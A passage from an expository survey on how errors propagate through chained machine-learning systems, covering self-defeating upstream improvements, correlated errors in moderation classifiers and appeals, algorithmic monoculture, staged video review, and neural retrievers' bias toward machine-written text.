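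Developers often can't warn the teams that rely on their model's scores, because they don't know who those teams are. A model may write its predictions to a log or a shared database that any team can read, and engineers with a deadline use whatever signal is easiest to get. Sculley and colleagues call these teams' systems "undeclared consumers". Some teams also train a small model to correct another model's output for a slightly different task, and then a third to correct the second. Eventually, improving any one of these models makes the whole system worse.

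Companies can limit the damage by controlling who may read a model's output. They can also keep a frozen copy of the old scores until each team has tested the new ones, though a frozen toxicity score will miss new slang. If a system had to alert a person after removing a set number of posts, someone would probably catch the mistake in the example, because removals would jump on the day of the update.

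Errors also pass between companies. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) points out that an update to a cloud image-recognition service can cause errors in the products of customers who use it. Those customers can't inspect the model, and the provider usually judges the update by the model's overall accuracy in isolation.

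### Why retraining may not help

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that improving one model can make the models that depend on it perform worse, even after they are all retrained. In the paper's simplest set-up, an upstream model *v* passes its output to a downstream model *w*, and separate teams train the two. The upstream team replaces *v* with *v*′, which does better on the upstream test. The downstream team then retrains *w* on the new output to get *w*′. If *w*′ does worse on the downstream test than *w* did, the paper calls the update a "self-defeating improvement".

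To find the cause, Wu and colleagues compare the downstream model with the best one that anybody could possibly build for the task. They split the difference in expected error into three parts:

error(*w*) − error(*w*\*) = [error(*w*†) − error(*w*\*)] + [error(*w*‡) − error(*w*†)] + [error(*w*) − error(*w*‡)]

Here *w*\* is the best possible model, *w*† is the best model that has to work from *v*'s output, and *w*‡ is the best model of the type the team has chosen. The three brackets are the upstream error, the approximation error and the estimation error. Invented figures show how the total can rise even when the upstream error falls.

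| Model | Error before the update | Error after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible (*w*\*) | 5% | 5% |
| Best that works from the upstream output (*w*†) | 8% | 7% |
| Best of the chosen type (*w*‡) | 10% | 11% |
| The one the team trains (*w*) | 13% | 15% |

The upstream error falls from 3 points to 2, so the new output is more useful for the downstream task. But the approximation error rises from 2 to 4 and the estimation error from 3 to 4, so users get a worse product.

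Upstream error can also rise when the upstream test rewards something the downstream model doesn't need. An image model that learns to separate cats from dogs may represent all dogs in nearly the same way, which makes it useless to a downstream model that has to tell breeds apart.

Approximation error rises when the downstream model is too simple to use the upstream model's better predictions. In Wu and colleagues' illustration, the upstream model predicts the positions of red and green points, and the downstream model has to separate the colours with a straight line. The old predictions were inaccurate, but a straight line happened to separate the colours well. The new predictions are closer to the true positions, where the boundary is curved, so no straight line separates the colours as well as before. A moderation rule with a single threshold has the same limitation.

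Estimation error comes from having too little data. In another illustration, the downstream team has six labelled examples. After the upstream improvement, the best boundary is more complicated, and six examples are too few to find it. A classifier for a language with few labelled posts would be vulnerable to this error.

Retraining means fitting a new model of the same type to the same number of examples. It can't recover information that the upstream model has discarded or turn a linear model into a nonlinear one.

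### Cars and pedestrians

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a system like those in self-driving cars. The upstream model compares the images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates how far each point shifts between them. Near objects shift more than distant ones, so the system can turn the shifts into a three-dimensional map. Two downstream models use the map, one to detect cars and the other pedestrians.

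The researchers trained the old upstream model to minimise errors in distance and the new one to minimise errors in the shift. The average error on the upstream test, which measures the shift, fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the detectors, using two designs, and measured average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

| Task | Detector design | With old upstream model | With new upstream model |
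|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians | Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians | Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, trained on nearby ones only | Point-RCNN | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, trained on nearby ones only | Frustum PointNet | 44.10 | 46.14 |

Car detection got slightly worse with both designs. The new upstream model's error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from 1.11 to 1.20 between 20 and 40 metres. Most cars in the data are fairly far away, so a rise in upstream error probably caused the decline.

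The pedestrian detection results are more surprising. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new upstream model was better, yet one design still lost almost seven points. Wu and colleagues think the detector had trouble learning what pedestrians look like because its training data also included distant ones, whose shapes had become noisier. When they trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the new upstream model helped both designs. Even so, Point-RCNN then scored 34.20, no better than the 34.42 it had scored before either change.

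The experiment's conditions are common on social media platforms, but it wasn't run on one and doesn't measure how often feeds have the same problem. For example, a spam classifier's test might count every post equally, while a visibility rule uses the classifier mainly on posts by small accounts. An update that improves the classifier on large accounts but makes it slightly worse on small ones could pass the test and still cause the rule to hide more posts that aren't spam.

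*On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) studied a system closer to a feed. Several retrieval models each propose an item from their own part of the catalogue, and a ranking model picks one of the proposals. Each retrieval model can learn from users' reactions to all items or only to those in its own part.

In one example, three items have average rewards of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. One retrieval model always proposes the first item, and the other chooses between the second and third. In the features available to this other model, the first item is the exact opposite of the third. If the model learns from all reactions, people's mild liking for the first item therefore lowers the model's estimate for the third from 1 to 0.375. It then proposes the second item, and the ranking model never receives the best one.

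A retrieval model that learned only from its own items would avoid the error in this case. But Hron and colleagues construct another case in which such a model proposes an item worth about 0.17 instead of one worth 1, while a model that learns from all items proposes the better one. They prove that in some cases either method does no better than random recommendation, even with unlimited data. In tests on synthetic data and Amazon product reviews, however, the two-stage systems did much better than any of their retrieval models alone. The researchers had no production system to test.

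Early errors are also not always the main problem. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review research papers, relies on a pipeline that sorts review comments, groups them and then judges disagreements. Mistakes in the first steps carried through but accounted for only a small fraction of the wrong judgements. The wrong judgements were concentrated in a subset of difficult papers. The first steps were fairly accurate, which limited the number of errors they could pass on.

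### Correlated errors and appeals

When a third model uses the outputs of two others, its accuracy depends on whether those two make the same mistakes. Suppose a platform has 50 harmful posts and 50 harmless ones, and removes a post only if two classifiers both flag it. Both catch all the harmful posts. The first also flags 20 harmless posts and the second flags 10 different ones, so they never both flag a harmless post and the platform makes no mistakes. The first team then improves its classifier until it gives exactly the same answers as the second. Its errors fall from 20 to 10, but now both classifiers flag the same 10 harmless posts and the platform removes them all. Retraining the final step can't help, because both classifiers flag these 10 posts just as they flag the harmful ones.

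Wu and colleagues call this a rise in "upstream compatibility error", meaning that the best version of one upstream model depends on the other. They suggest this error could arise between models that predict ad clicks and models that predict purchases. People can buy only after they click, so the two models learn from closely related data and may make related mistakes.

Appeals depend on the second decision-maker noticing what the first one missed. In an illustrative case with the rates from the earlier example of staged review, a platform that removes everything its classifier flags makes 9,500 correct removals and 9,900 wrongful ones per million posts. Everyone whose post was wrongly removed appeals, and a second model decides. If that model's errors are independent of the classifier's and it upholds 10% of the wrongful removals, 990 stand, compared with 7,920 if it tends to make the same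 errors and upholds 80%.

An ordinary test of the second model may not show which of these situations the platform is in. A model that misjudges 10% of all harmless posts could misjudge 10% of those the classifier flagged, or it could misjudge 80% of those and about 9% of the rest. It would score the same on a random sample of harmless posts in either case, so the platform has to test it on the harmless posts that the classifier flagged.

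| | Independent errors | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals before appeal | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Reversed on appeal | 8,910 | 1,980 |
| Still removed | 990 | 7,920 |
| Wrongful share of the removals that stand | 9% | 45% |
| Reversals as a share of all original removals | 46% | 10% |

The table assumes that the appeal model upholds every correct removal. The bottom row shows why it is misleading to judge a classifier by how often people win their appeals. In both columns, 51% of the classifier's removals are wrong, but it looks much better when the appeal model shares its errors.

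*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, proposes a more careful way to use appeals. With each reversal, the platform admits that a removal was wrong, so the number of reversals sets a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. If a platform removes a million posts, promises that at most 3% of removals are wrong and then reverses 47,000, it has broken that promise. Many people never appeal, but further appeals could only raise the minimum. The conclusion would fail only if more than 36.2% of the reversals were not admissions of error, for instance because the platform restored posts out of goodwill.

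Failing this check proves that a platform has missed its target, but passing it doesn't prove that the target has been met. Agarwal and colleagues warn that if the classifier, the appeal reviewer and the internal auditors all misread a policy in the same way, there will be fewer reversals and the audit will look better, so the check "fails silently". In the example, a platform with a 15% target would fail the check if errors were independent but pass if they were shared.

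When a model reviews its own work, a different model may make a better second reviewer than the same model again. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. One review by the model that wrote the pieces and one by a different model together caught 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from the second model being more capable rather than from it being different.

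Running the same training process again is cheaper than finding a different model. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) worked out when retraining helps by studying the probability that all *k* models get the same case wrong. If each model has a probability *q* of misjudging a post and learns from its own independent data, the probability that all *k* misjudge it is *q*ᵏ. For three models that each err with probability 0.1, this is one in a thousand.

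If the models share one dataset, whether they make the same errors depends on where the errors come from. Training involves random choices, so one model may misjudge a post by chance, and another trained on the same data may get it right. But if the dataset has no examples of a certain dialect, every model trained on it may fail on that dialect. When one post in 1,000 is in the dialect, a random sample of 1,000 posts has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of containing none. Getting this chance below 1% takes about 4,600 posts. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, more data is the only way to make such joint failures rare.

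### When everyone uses the same model

The wider worry about shared models is called "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared model can do harm even when nothing unusual happens and the model is better than what it replaces.

In the main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

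In a small example of the problem, three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 2 for recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm.) A firm's hire then has the following expected value.

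| | Rival uses algorithm | Rival uses recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses algorithm | 61.9 | 64.1 |
| Firm uses recruiter | 61.4 | 62.1 |

Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both choose it, each gets 61.9, less than the 62.1 each would have got if both had kept their recruiters. When the firms share a ranking, the one that hires second has to take the second candidate because its rival has hired the first, whereas with its own ranking it would often get its first choice.

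The theorem needs two conditions. The first concerns two independent and equally accurate rankings, π and σ:

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

Here π₁ and π₂ are the values of the candidates that π places first and second. When the two rankings disagree about who is best, π's first choice must still be worth more on average than its second. The other condition is that a firm hiring second with its own recruiter does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because the first firm is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

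The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a recruiter. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own recruiter. The firm will switch if the algorithm becomes accurate enough, so at some level of accuracy in between, it is indifferent. At that level, two firms that share the algorithm each do as well as a firm that uses a recruiter against a rival with the algorithm. By the second condition, a firm with a recruiter would do better if its rival used a recruiter too. Both firms would therefore be better off with recruiters, and this remains true if the algorithm improves just enough to make both of them adopt it.

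Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold with three candidates if each ranking orders the candidates by their true values plus random Gaussian or Laplacian noise. They can fail with Laplacian noise and 15 candidates. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing a ranking makes no difference. The losses in the paper's numerical examples are small, about 4% in one case with two firms and 0.2% in one with three.

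In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) limit the loss that results when any number of firms each pursue their own interest. If candidates' values are never negative and every ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, the best achievable total is at most twice what the firms get. A ranking that is systematically biased against some candidates can break the assumption about order, and without that assumption the loss can be any size.

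Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the common claim that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. They accept that several different algorithms together hold more information than a single algorithm of similar quality, but note that firms could combine them into one shared ensemble, if practical. They also think bias may be easier to find when every outcome depends on one ranking.

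Hedden and Raghavan's argument about jobs applies to ranking a feed, where the number of places is fixed and one post moves up when another moves down. It doesn't apply to removal, because a platform can remove any number of posts or accounts that score above a threshold. They agree that a shared model excludes more people from everything when each decision depends on a fixed threshold. Suppose three platforms each wrongly ban 1% of innocent users. If their errors are independent, about 3% of innocent users who are on all three will lose at least one account, but only one in a million will lose all of them. If the platforms buy the same model and use the same threshold, 1% will lose all three accounts and the rest will lose none.

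## Tests that run several models on the same inputs

Researchers can measure how often moderation models make the same mistakes by giving several of them identical posts and comparing the verdicts.

### Models that disagree

Bluesky suits this kind of test because the social network publishes its posts and the labels its moderation service attaches to them. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, used this data to build the benchmark ModerationBench, which has four sets of 1,000 posts each. They drew the first set at random and the second from posts that Bluesky had labelled. The third contained unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and the fourth contained posts by verified organisations such as news outlets. Two of the researchers judged every post by Bluesky's definitions, and a colleague settled most of their disagreements.

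In Bluesky's own small moderation pipeline, a commercial classifier from the company Hive scores images, and hand-written rules turn the scores into labels, such as "self-harm" for a score of 0.96 or above. Human moderators add the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. Majumdar and colleagues compared this system with general-purpose models that can read text and images, after giving each model a detailed version of Bluesky's policy. The table shows the results on the random posts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke the rules, recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flagged, and F1 combines the two.

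| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Gemini's F1 was nearly three times Bluesky's, but if a platform removed every post Gemini flagged, 45% of the removals would be wrong, whereas all of Bluesky's labels in this set were right. The recall figures depend on fewer than 30 posts, because only 2.7% of the random posts broke the rules. The unlabelled posts that resembled labelled ones are stronger evidence against Bluesky's system. The researchers judged 34.6% of them to be violations, and Gemini caught 87% of those violations.

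The models usually agreed with one another. Gemma and Qwen disagreed most on the posts that Bluesky had labelled, where their agreement was still 0.78 on a scale that corrects for chance and on which 1 is perfect. To find out why they sometimes differed, Majumdar and colleagues asked each model to support its label with excerpts from the 177-rule policy. When the labels matched, the two models relied on much the same rules, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between how often each cited them. The correlation fell to 0.58 when the labels differed. On posts that Gemma called rude and Qwen called safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, and Qwen more often cited the exceptions.

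Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the models interpret one policy in different ways. The citations fit this explanation but can't prove it, because a model that has labelled a post rude is likely to cite the rule on rudeness whatever the reason for the label. These cases were also hard for people to judge. When two of the researchers reviewed the disputes between "rude" and "safe", they agreed on which model had made the better decision only 40% of the time.

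The gaps can be much wider when models have no written policy to follow. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven systems more than 1.3 million sentences and deliberately left out any definition of hate speech. They built the sentences from templates, so that the same insult appeared with each of 125 groups. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 on Google's Perspective API to 0.94 on Mistral's moderation service. For hateful sentences about "woke people", Mistral's service gave 0.94 and OpenAI's gave 0.42. Positive sentences also got different scores, with those about white nationalists scoring above 0.99 on Mistral's service and 0.02 on OpenAI's.

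Each service has its own threshold for flagging a sentence, so two services can give different scores and still reach the same verdict. They can also reach different verdicts from the same score. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that Mistral's service flags a sentence as hateful above 0.629 and OpenAI's above about 0.40, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence that both score at 0.5. A platform that chooses its own thresholds could narrow or widen these gaps, and a test of the default settings can't show which. The tested models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also several generations old.

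A written definition does not always help. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four recent models on 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven different groups. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95%. Yet one model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. It classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

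Wang and Song then added a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap fell only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The definition did not mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 points to 6.7. Another model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, missed only two of the hateful sentences about women. Its overall accuracy was almost the same as Hy4's, so a platform that chose between them on accuracy alone could unknowingly make a large change in how well it protected women.

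Even copies of a single model can classify the same post differently. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained a toxicity classifier 40 times and changed only the random seed, a number that sets some of the model's starting values and the order of its training data. They kept the 35 copies that were about as accurate as the published version. For 34% of the test posts, at least one copy gave a different classification from the others. This figure rises with the number of copies, since one differing classification is enough for a post to count. The average pair of copies disagreed on 8.3% of the posts.

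At least two copies disagreed with each other on 35% of anti-LGBTQ posts, compared with about 30% of posts attacking women or men. The copies also disagreed on some posts that all the human annotators had judged alike. The datasets were deliberately difficult, so the disagreement rate on ordinary posts is probably lower. But a company that deploys only one copy can't tell which of its decisions depended on the random seed, and neither can an author whose post is removed.

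When models disagree, people's outcomes depend on which model a platform uses. If two models each wrongly flag 10 of 100 harmless posts, with no overlap, switching models changes the verdict on 20. But disagreement also gives authors whose posts were wrongly flagged a chance to win an appeal to a second model. They would lose that chance if both models made the same errors. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on such disagreements, therefore finds a case for controlled variety among models where the greater worry is that they all exclude the same people.

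### Failing the same people

The main study of uniform exclusion is *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023). It examined commercial services that recognise emotions in faces, understand spoken commands or judge whether a text is positive or negative. It did not test moderation systems. The data cover three services for each task, from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and include their answers on eleven datasets for each year from 2020 to 2022.

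Toups and colleagues arranged the results in a table with a row for each item and a column for each service, and marked every error. A row with errors in all three columns is a "systemic failure", meaning that no service worked for that person. They then compared the rate of systemic failures with the rate expected if the services failed independently, which is the product of the three error rates.

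| Dataset | Task | Error rate of best service | All three wrong, expected | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFNET | Emotions in faces | 27.7% | 3.2% | 17.8% |
| DIGIT | Spoken commands | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| WAIMAI | Positive or negative text | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| SHOP | Positive or negative text | 7.8% | 0.1% | 3.9% |

On all eleven datasets, the three services all failed on the same input more often than expected. The rate of these shared failures was often about half the best service's error rate, so when the best service failed someone, there was only about an even chance that at least one of the others would work.

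Improving one service mostly helped people who already had another that worked, and did little for those whom every service failed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's error rate on WAIMAI fell by 2.5 percentage points. Its new version corrected 78 items on which all three services had failed, but its new errors left all three failing on 78 others. Across all the improvements in the data, both other services had failed on 27% of the items the improved service could have fixed, but on only about 10% of the items it did fix.

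Models probably fail on the same items partly because some items are harder than others, and models fix the easier ones first. In one set of faces, the services failed together more often on images that human annotators disagreed about, but they also failed together on some images that people found easy. To explain the results by difficulty alone, Toups and colleagues had to assume that about a quarter of the items were roughly three and a half times as hard as average.

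*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) raises the more general objection that models agree "too much" only relative to some baseline, and the choice of baseline is a judgement. Whether they appear to agree too much also depends on which models and items the researchers include. These choices matter less to a person whom every service has failed, but they affect how much of the failure anyone can attribute to similarity between the models.

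Later studies found the same pattern in language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that pairs of models often agreed even when both were wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote sometimes missed a correct answer that one of the models had given. A platform that polls several moderation models may have the same problem.

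The closest replication in moderation is Wang and Song's test. All four models were wrong on 26 of 3,728 sentences, when about 2.7 would be expected if their errors were independent. Wang and Song calculated that baseline separately for each type of sentence, which removes some of the effect of differences in difficulty. But 24 of the 26 were attacks such as "You are human garbage", which the benchmark labels as not hateful because they do not target a protected group. Many platforms would want to remove these under a rule against harassment. The models apply a broader definition of hate speech than the benchmark does, and whether that is an error depends on the platform's rules.

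### Shared base models

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law argued in 2025 that platforms inherit the same bias when they build on the same base model, a large general model that companies adapt for their own products. Toups and colleagues suspected something similar but couldn't test it because the companies disclosed too little about how they had built their services.

The evidence supports part of the argument. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models with shared characteristics made more of the same errors. For instance, two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. In Gomez and colleagues' experiment, copies built from the same base model and trained on the same data also shared most of their mistakes. On one dataset, the published version was wrong on 42% of posts. If the copies were about as accurate as that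 version, a typical pair must have both been wrong on about 38% of posts, because they disagreed on only 8.4%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 18%.

Other results show that models with the same base can still disagree. Majumdar and colleagues gave the same Bluesky policy to Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, and Llama 4 Scout, the general model it is based on. On posts that Bluesky had labelled, Llama 4 Scout flagged 92% and Llama Guard 4 only 55%, while on posts by verified organisations Llama Guard 4 flagged more than twice as many as Llama 4 Scout. Further training on a different set of safety categories had changed Llama Guard 4's behaviour a great deal.

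Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no direct link between the two models. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, so the most accurate candidates for a platform's second reviewer may be the most likely to repeat the first model's mistakes.

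The centre is therefore right that a shared base can spread a bias, but a platform can't judge its exposure from its suppliers' names. It would have to run its models on the same posts and compare their errors. None of these studies did this with the full set of models that competing platforms use.

### A cheap filter before a large model

In staged review, the first model filters the posts that the next one receives, so the models do not run on the same inputs. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) describes such a system at TikTok, which considered it too expensive to run a large model on every new video. The first stage compares each upload with a bank of known high-risk videos and passes on only the uploads that are similar enough. This removes 97.5% of the traffic and cuts the computing cost to 1.5% of what it would be if the large model ran on every video.

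The large model then classifies the remaining videos. On a test set of 50,000 videos, it had an F1 score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for a conventional classifier. In live tests on 12 types of violation, the new system took automatic action on 41% more videos, and its precision rose by 19%.

These results do not show how many harmful videos the filter discarded. The researchers took all 50,000 test videos from those that the filter had passed, so its misses could not affect the score. They describe the filter's recall as high without giving a figure, and they acknowledge a risk of missed detections. For the whole system,

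overall recall = filter's recall × large model's recall on the videos it receives.

Suppose 10,000 of a million uploaded videos break the rules. The filter sends 25,000 videos to the large model, including 90% of the harmful ones, and misses the other 1,000 harmful videos. If the large model catches 90% of the harmful videos it receives, the system catches 81% overall. A perfect large model would raise this only to 90%. If the filter caught just half of the harmful videos, the large model could still get the same score on its own test, but the system would catch 45%.

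Measuring how many harmful videos the filter discards is possible but takes a lot of labelling. In this example, about one discarded video in a thousand is harmful, so a random sample of 50,000 discarded videos would contain about 51 harmful ones. That is enough for a rough overall estimate, but not for separate estimates of 12 types of violation. The filter is probably most likely to miss new kinds of harm, because it relies on similarity and has nothing to compare them with until somebody adds an example. The design lets TikTok add examples quickly once it knows about a new harm.

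A video dropped from review could be checked again if viewers report it, but by then they have already seen it. In one use of a large moderation model at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, viewers are effectively the first filter. According to *VLM as Policy* (2025), the model examines a video only after people have reported it more than five times. This saves computing and directs the model to likely violations, but it delays review.

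Platforms can also use a model's confidence to decide which cases need a closer look, but this works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In Wang and Song's test, MiniMax reported a confidence of at least 0.9 on 84% of its errors, so a rule that sent everything below 0.9 to a person would catch only 16% of them. Confidence was a much better guide to errors in two of the other models. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) found a similar difference between two models that return choices and probabilities instead of written answers. One model's confidence was useful for selecting cases for review in several tests, while the other's was less useful.

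When a model passes posts to human reviewers, the number of reviewers also limits how much the system can catch. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that classifiers were too inaccurate to remove tweets automatically but consistently ranked hateful ones near the top, which makes them suitable for choosing what reviewers see first. Still, on average, 38% of the tweets in the top-ranked 0.5% were offensive but not hateful. In the study's simulation, platforms had too few moderators to substantially reduce people's exposure to hate, even when classifiers ranked the tweets for them.

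Another way to save money is to use a large model to train a small one, which then checks every video. *MatchLM2Lite* (2026) tested such a model for detecting copied videos on a short-video platform. In a two-week experiment on 10% of the platform's traffic, some users had the new model and others the old one. The new model reduced the rate at which people viewed copied videos by 2.5%, with no significant change in the time they spent on the platform.

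A live experiment like this includes the platform's actual thresholds and people's reactions, which a test on stored posts leaves out. Viewers may scroll past a video, report it or spend less time on the app, and authors may appeal or upload it again. But the experiment's two main measures were time spent and views of copied videos, and neither would show whether the model had mistaken an original video for a copy. To find those mistakes, the platform would need to look at appeals or check a sample of the flagged videos by hand.

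## Experiments on search with generated answers

A generated search answer depends on the retriever, the re-ranker and the language model each working correctly in turn. Suppose the retriever and re-ranker deliver the right page for 90% of queries, and the language model uses that page faithfully in 95% of those cases. Then 85.5% of answers (0.90 × 0.95) are faithful to the right page.

That figure can differ from the share of correct answers. When the right page is missing, the language model may still give the correct answer based on its training. If the page contains a mistake, a faithful summary repeats it. A test therefore has to measure accuracy and grounding separately.

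The average also doesn't show which users get the bad answers. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 queries are about topics with little reliable material, such as an interaction between two rarely used drugs.

| Queries | Number | Right page retrieved | Page then used faithfully | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-covered subjects | 900 | 860 | 831 | 92% |
| Thinly covered subjects | 100 | 40 | 24 | 24% |
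| All | 1,000 | 900 | 855 | 85.5% |

The totals match the first calculation, but people who ask about thinly covered subjects get a grounded and faithful answer only 24% of the time. Both steps do badly on these queries because there are few good pages to find. The retriever mostly returns near misses, and even when it also returns the right page, the language model may blend it with the others. This overlap makes the overall success rate look better, because two faults on the same query spoil only one answer.

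### Retrievers and machine-written text

Language models now write many web pages, so a retriever may have to choose between a person's page and a machine-written one with the same content. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested that choice in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They took one dataset of scientific claims with matching abstracts and another of questions with matching Wikipedia pages, had the language model Llama 2 rewrite every document, and put both versions in one index. Judges who did not know the source of either version found the two equally relevant in 99 of 100 sampled cases.

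Their measure of bias is

relative difference = (H − M) / (½ × (H + M)),

where H and M score how well the system ranks relevant human-written and machine-written documents. A negative result means that the machine-written versions rank higher. On the scientific claims, a neural retriever called ANCE put a relevant human-written abstract first for 15.3% of queries and a machine-written one first for 24.7%, a relative difference of −47%. Three other neural retrievers ranged from −25.5% to −45.3%. When the score covered the top five results instead of only the first, the differences for all four shrank to between −5.5% and −14.2%. The preference mostly decided which of two near-identical pages came first. That changes little for the reader, but the person who wrote the original may lose the visit.

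A standard test would have missed this, because each retriever performed about equally well on the two collections when tested on them separately. Testing only the first stage of a pipeline can even give the wrong answer about which texts the full pipeline favours. BM25, an older method that matches words, favoured the human-written abstracts. Dai and colleagues then added neural re-rankers, which reordered BM25's top 100 results.

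| System | Human-written abstract first | Machine-written abstract first | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 26.7% | 21.0% | +23.9% |
| BM25, then MiniLM | 21.3% | 32.7% | −42.2% |
| BM25, then monoT5 | 19.7% | 39.7% | −67.3% |

An audit of BM25 alone would find a bias toward human writing, even though the full system has the opposite bias. The company would still have a good reason to add monoT5, which raised the share of queries with a relevant abstract in first place, human or generated, from 47.7% to 59.4%. More than 1,000 experiments on a larger benchmark, *Cocktail* (2024), showed the same trade-off between ranking quality and this bias.

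Researchers disagree about why retrievers favour machine-written text. Dai and colleagues pointed out that most neural retrievers grew out of language models, and that machine-written text has lower perplexity, meaning that each next word is easier for a language model to predict. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) developed this explanation. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the original result but noticed that all four retrievers had been trained on MS MARCO, a large set of queries and pages that people had marked as relevant. The retriever Contriever favoured human-written abstracts by 19.9% before that training and machine-written ones by 25.5% after it. Another, E5, strongly favoured machine-written text on one dataset and human-written text on the other before the training. Xion and Nejdl also measured perplexity with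 the retrievers' own internal representations, and found that it agreed with relevance hardly better than chance.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, extended the comparison to 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels all favoured machine-written text on all 14 datasets, though some of the differences were small. General-purpose retrievers gave mixed results. Huang and colleagues suggest that the pages people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent and specific than the rest, so retrievers learn to favour those traits, and machine-written text has both. The correlation between a page's perplexity and its score was only about −0.03 to −0.02, so predictability can't explain much of this preference by itself.

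The training explanation has better evidence and is also more hopeful, because changing the training can reduce the bias. Huang and colleagues did this by choosing training examples in which relevant and irrelevant pages were equally fluent. Training can also make the bias worse. In Xion and Nejdl's tests, retrievers trained on machine-written documents became strongly biased toward them.

### Language models as choosers

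Language models also choose between texts after retrieval, for instance when a shopping assistant recommends one product. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) studied such choices in *AI-AI Bias*, an early version of a paper that PNAS published in 2025. They copied the design of hiring studies that send employers identical applications under different names. A model was given two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and told to pick an item. The items were 109 products and 100 scientific papers, and each pair was shown in both orders.

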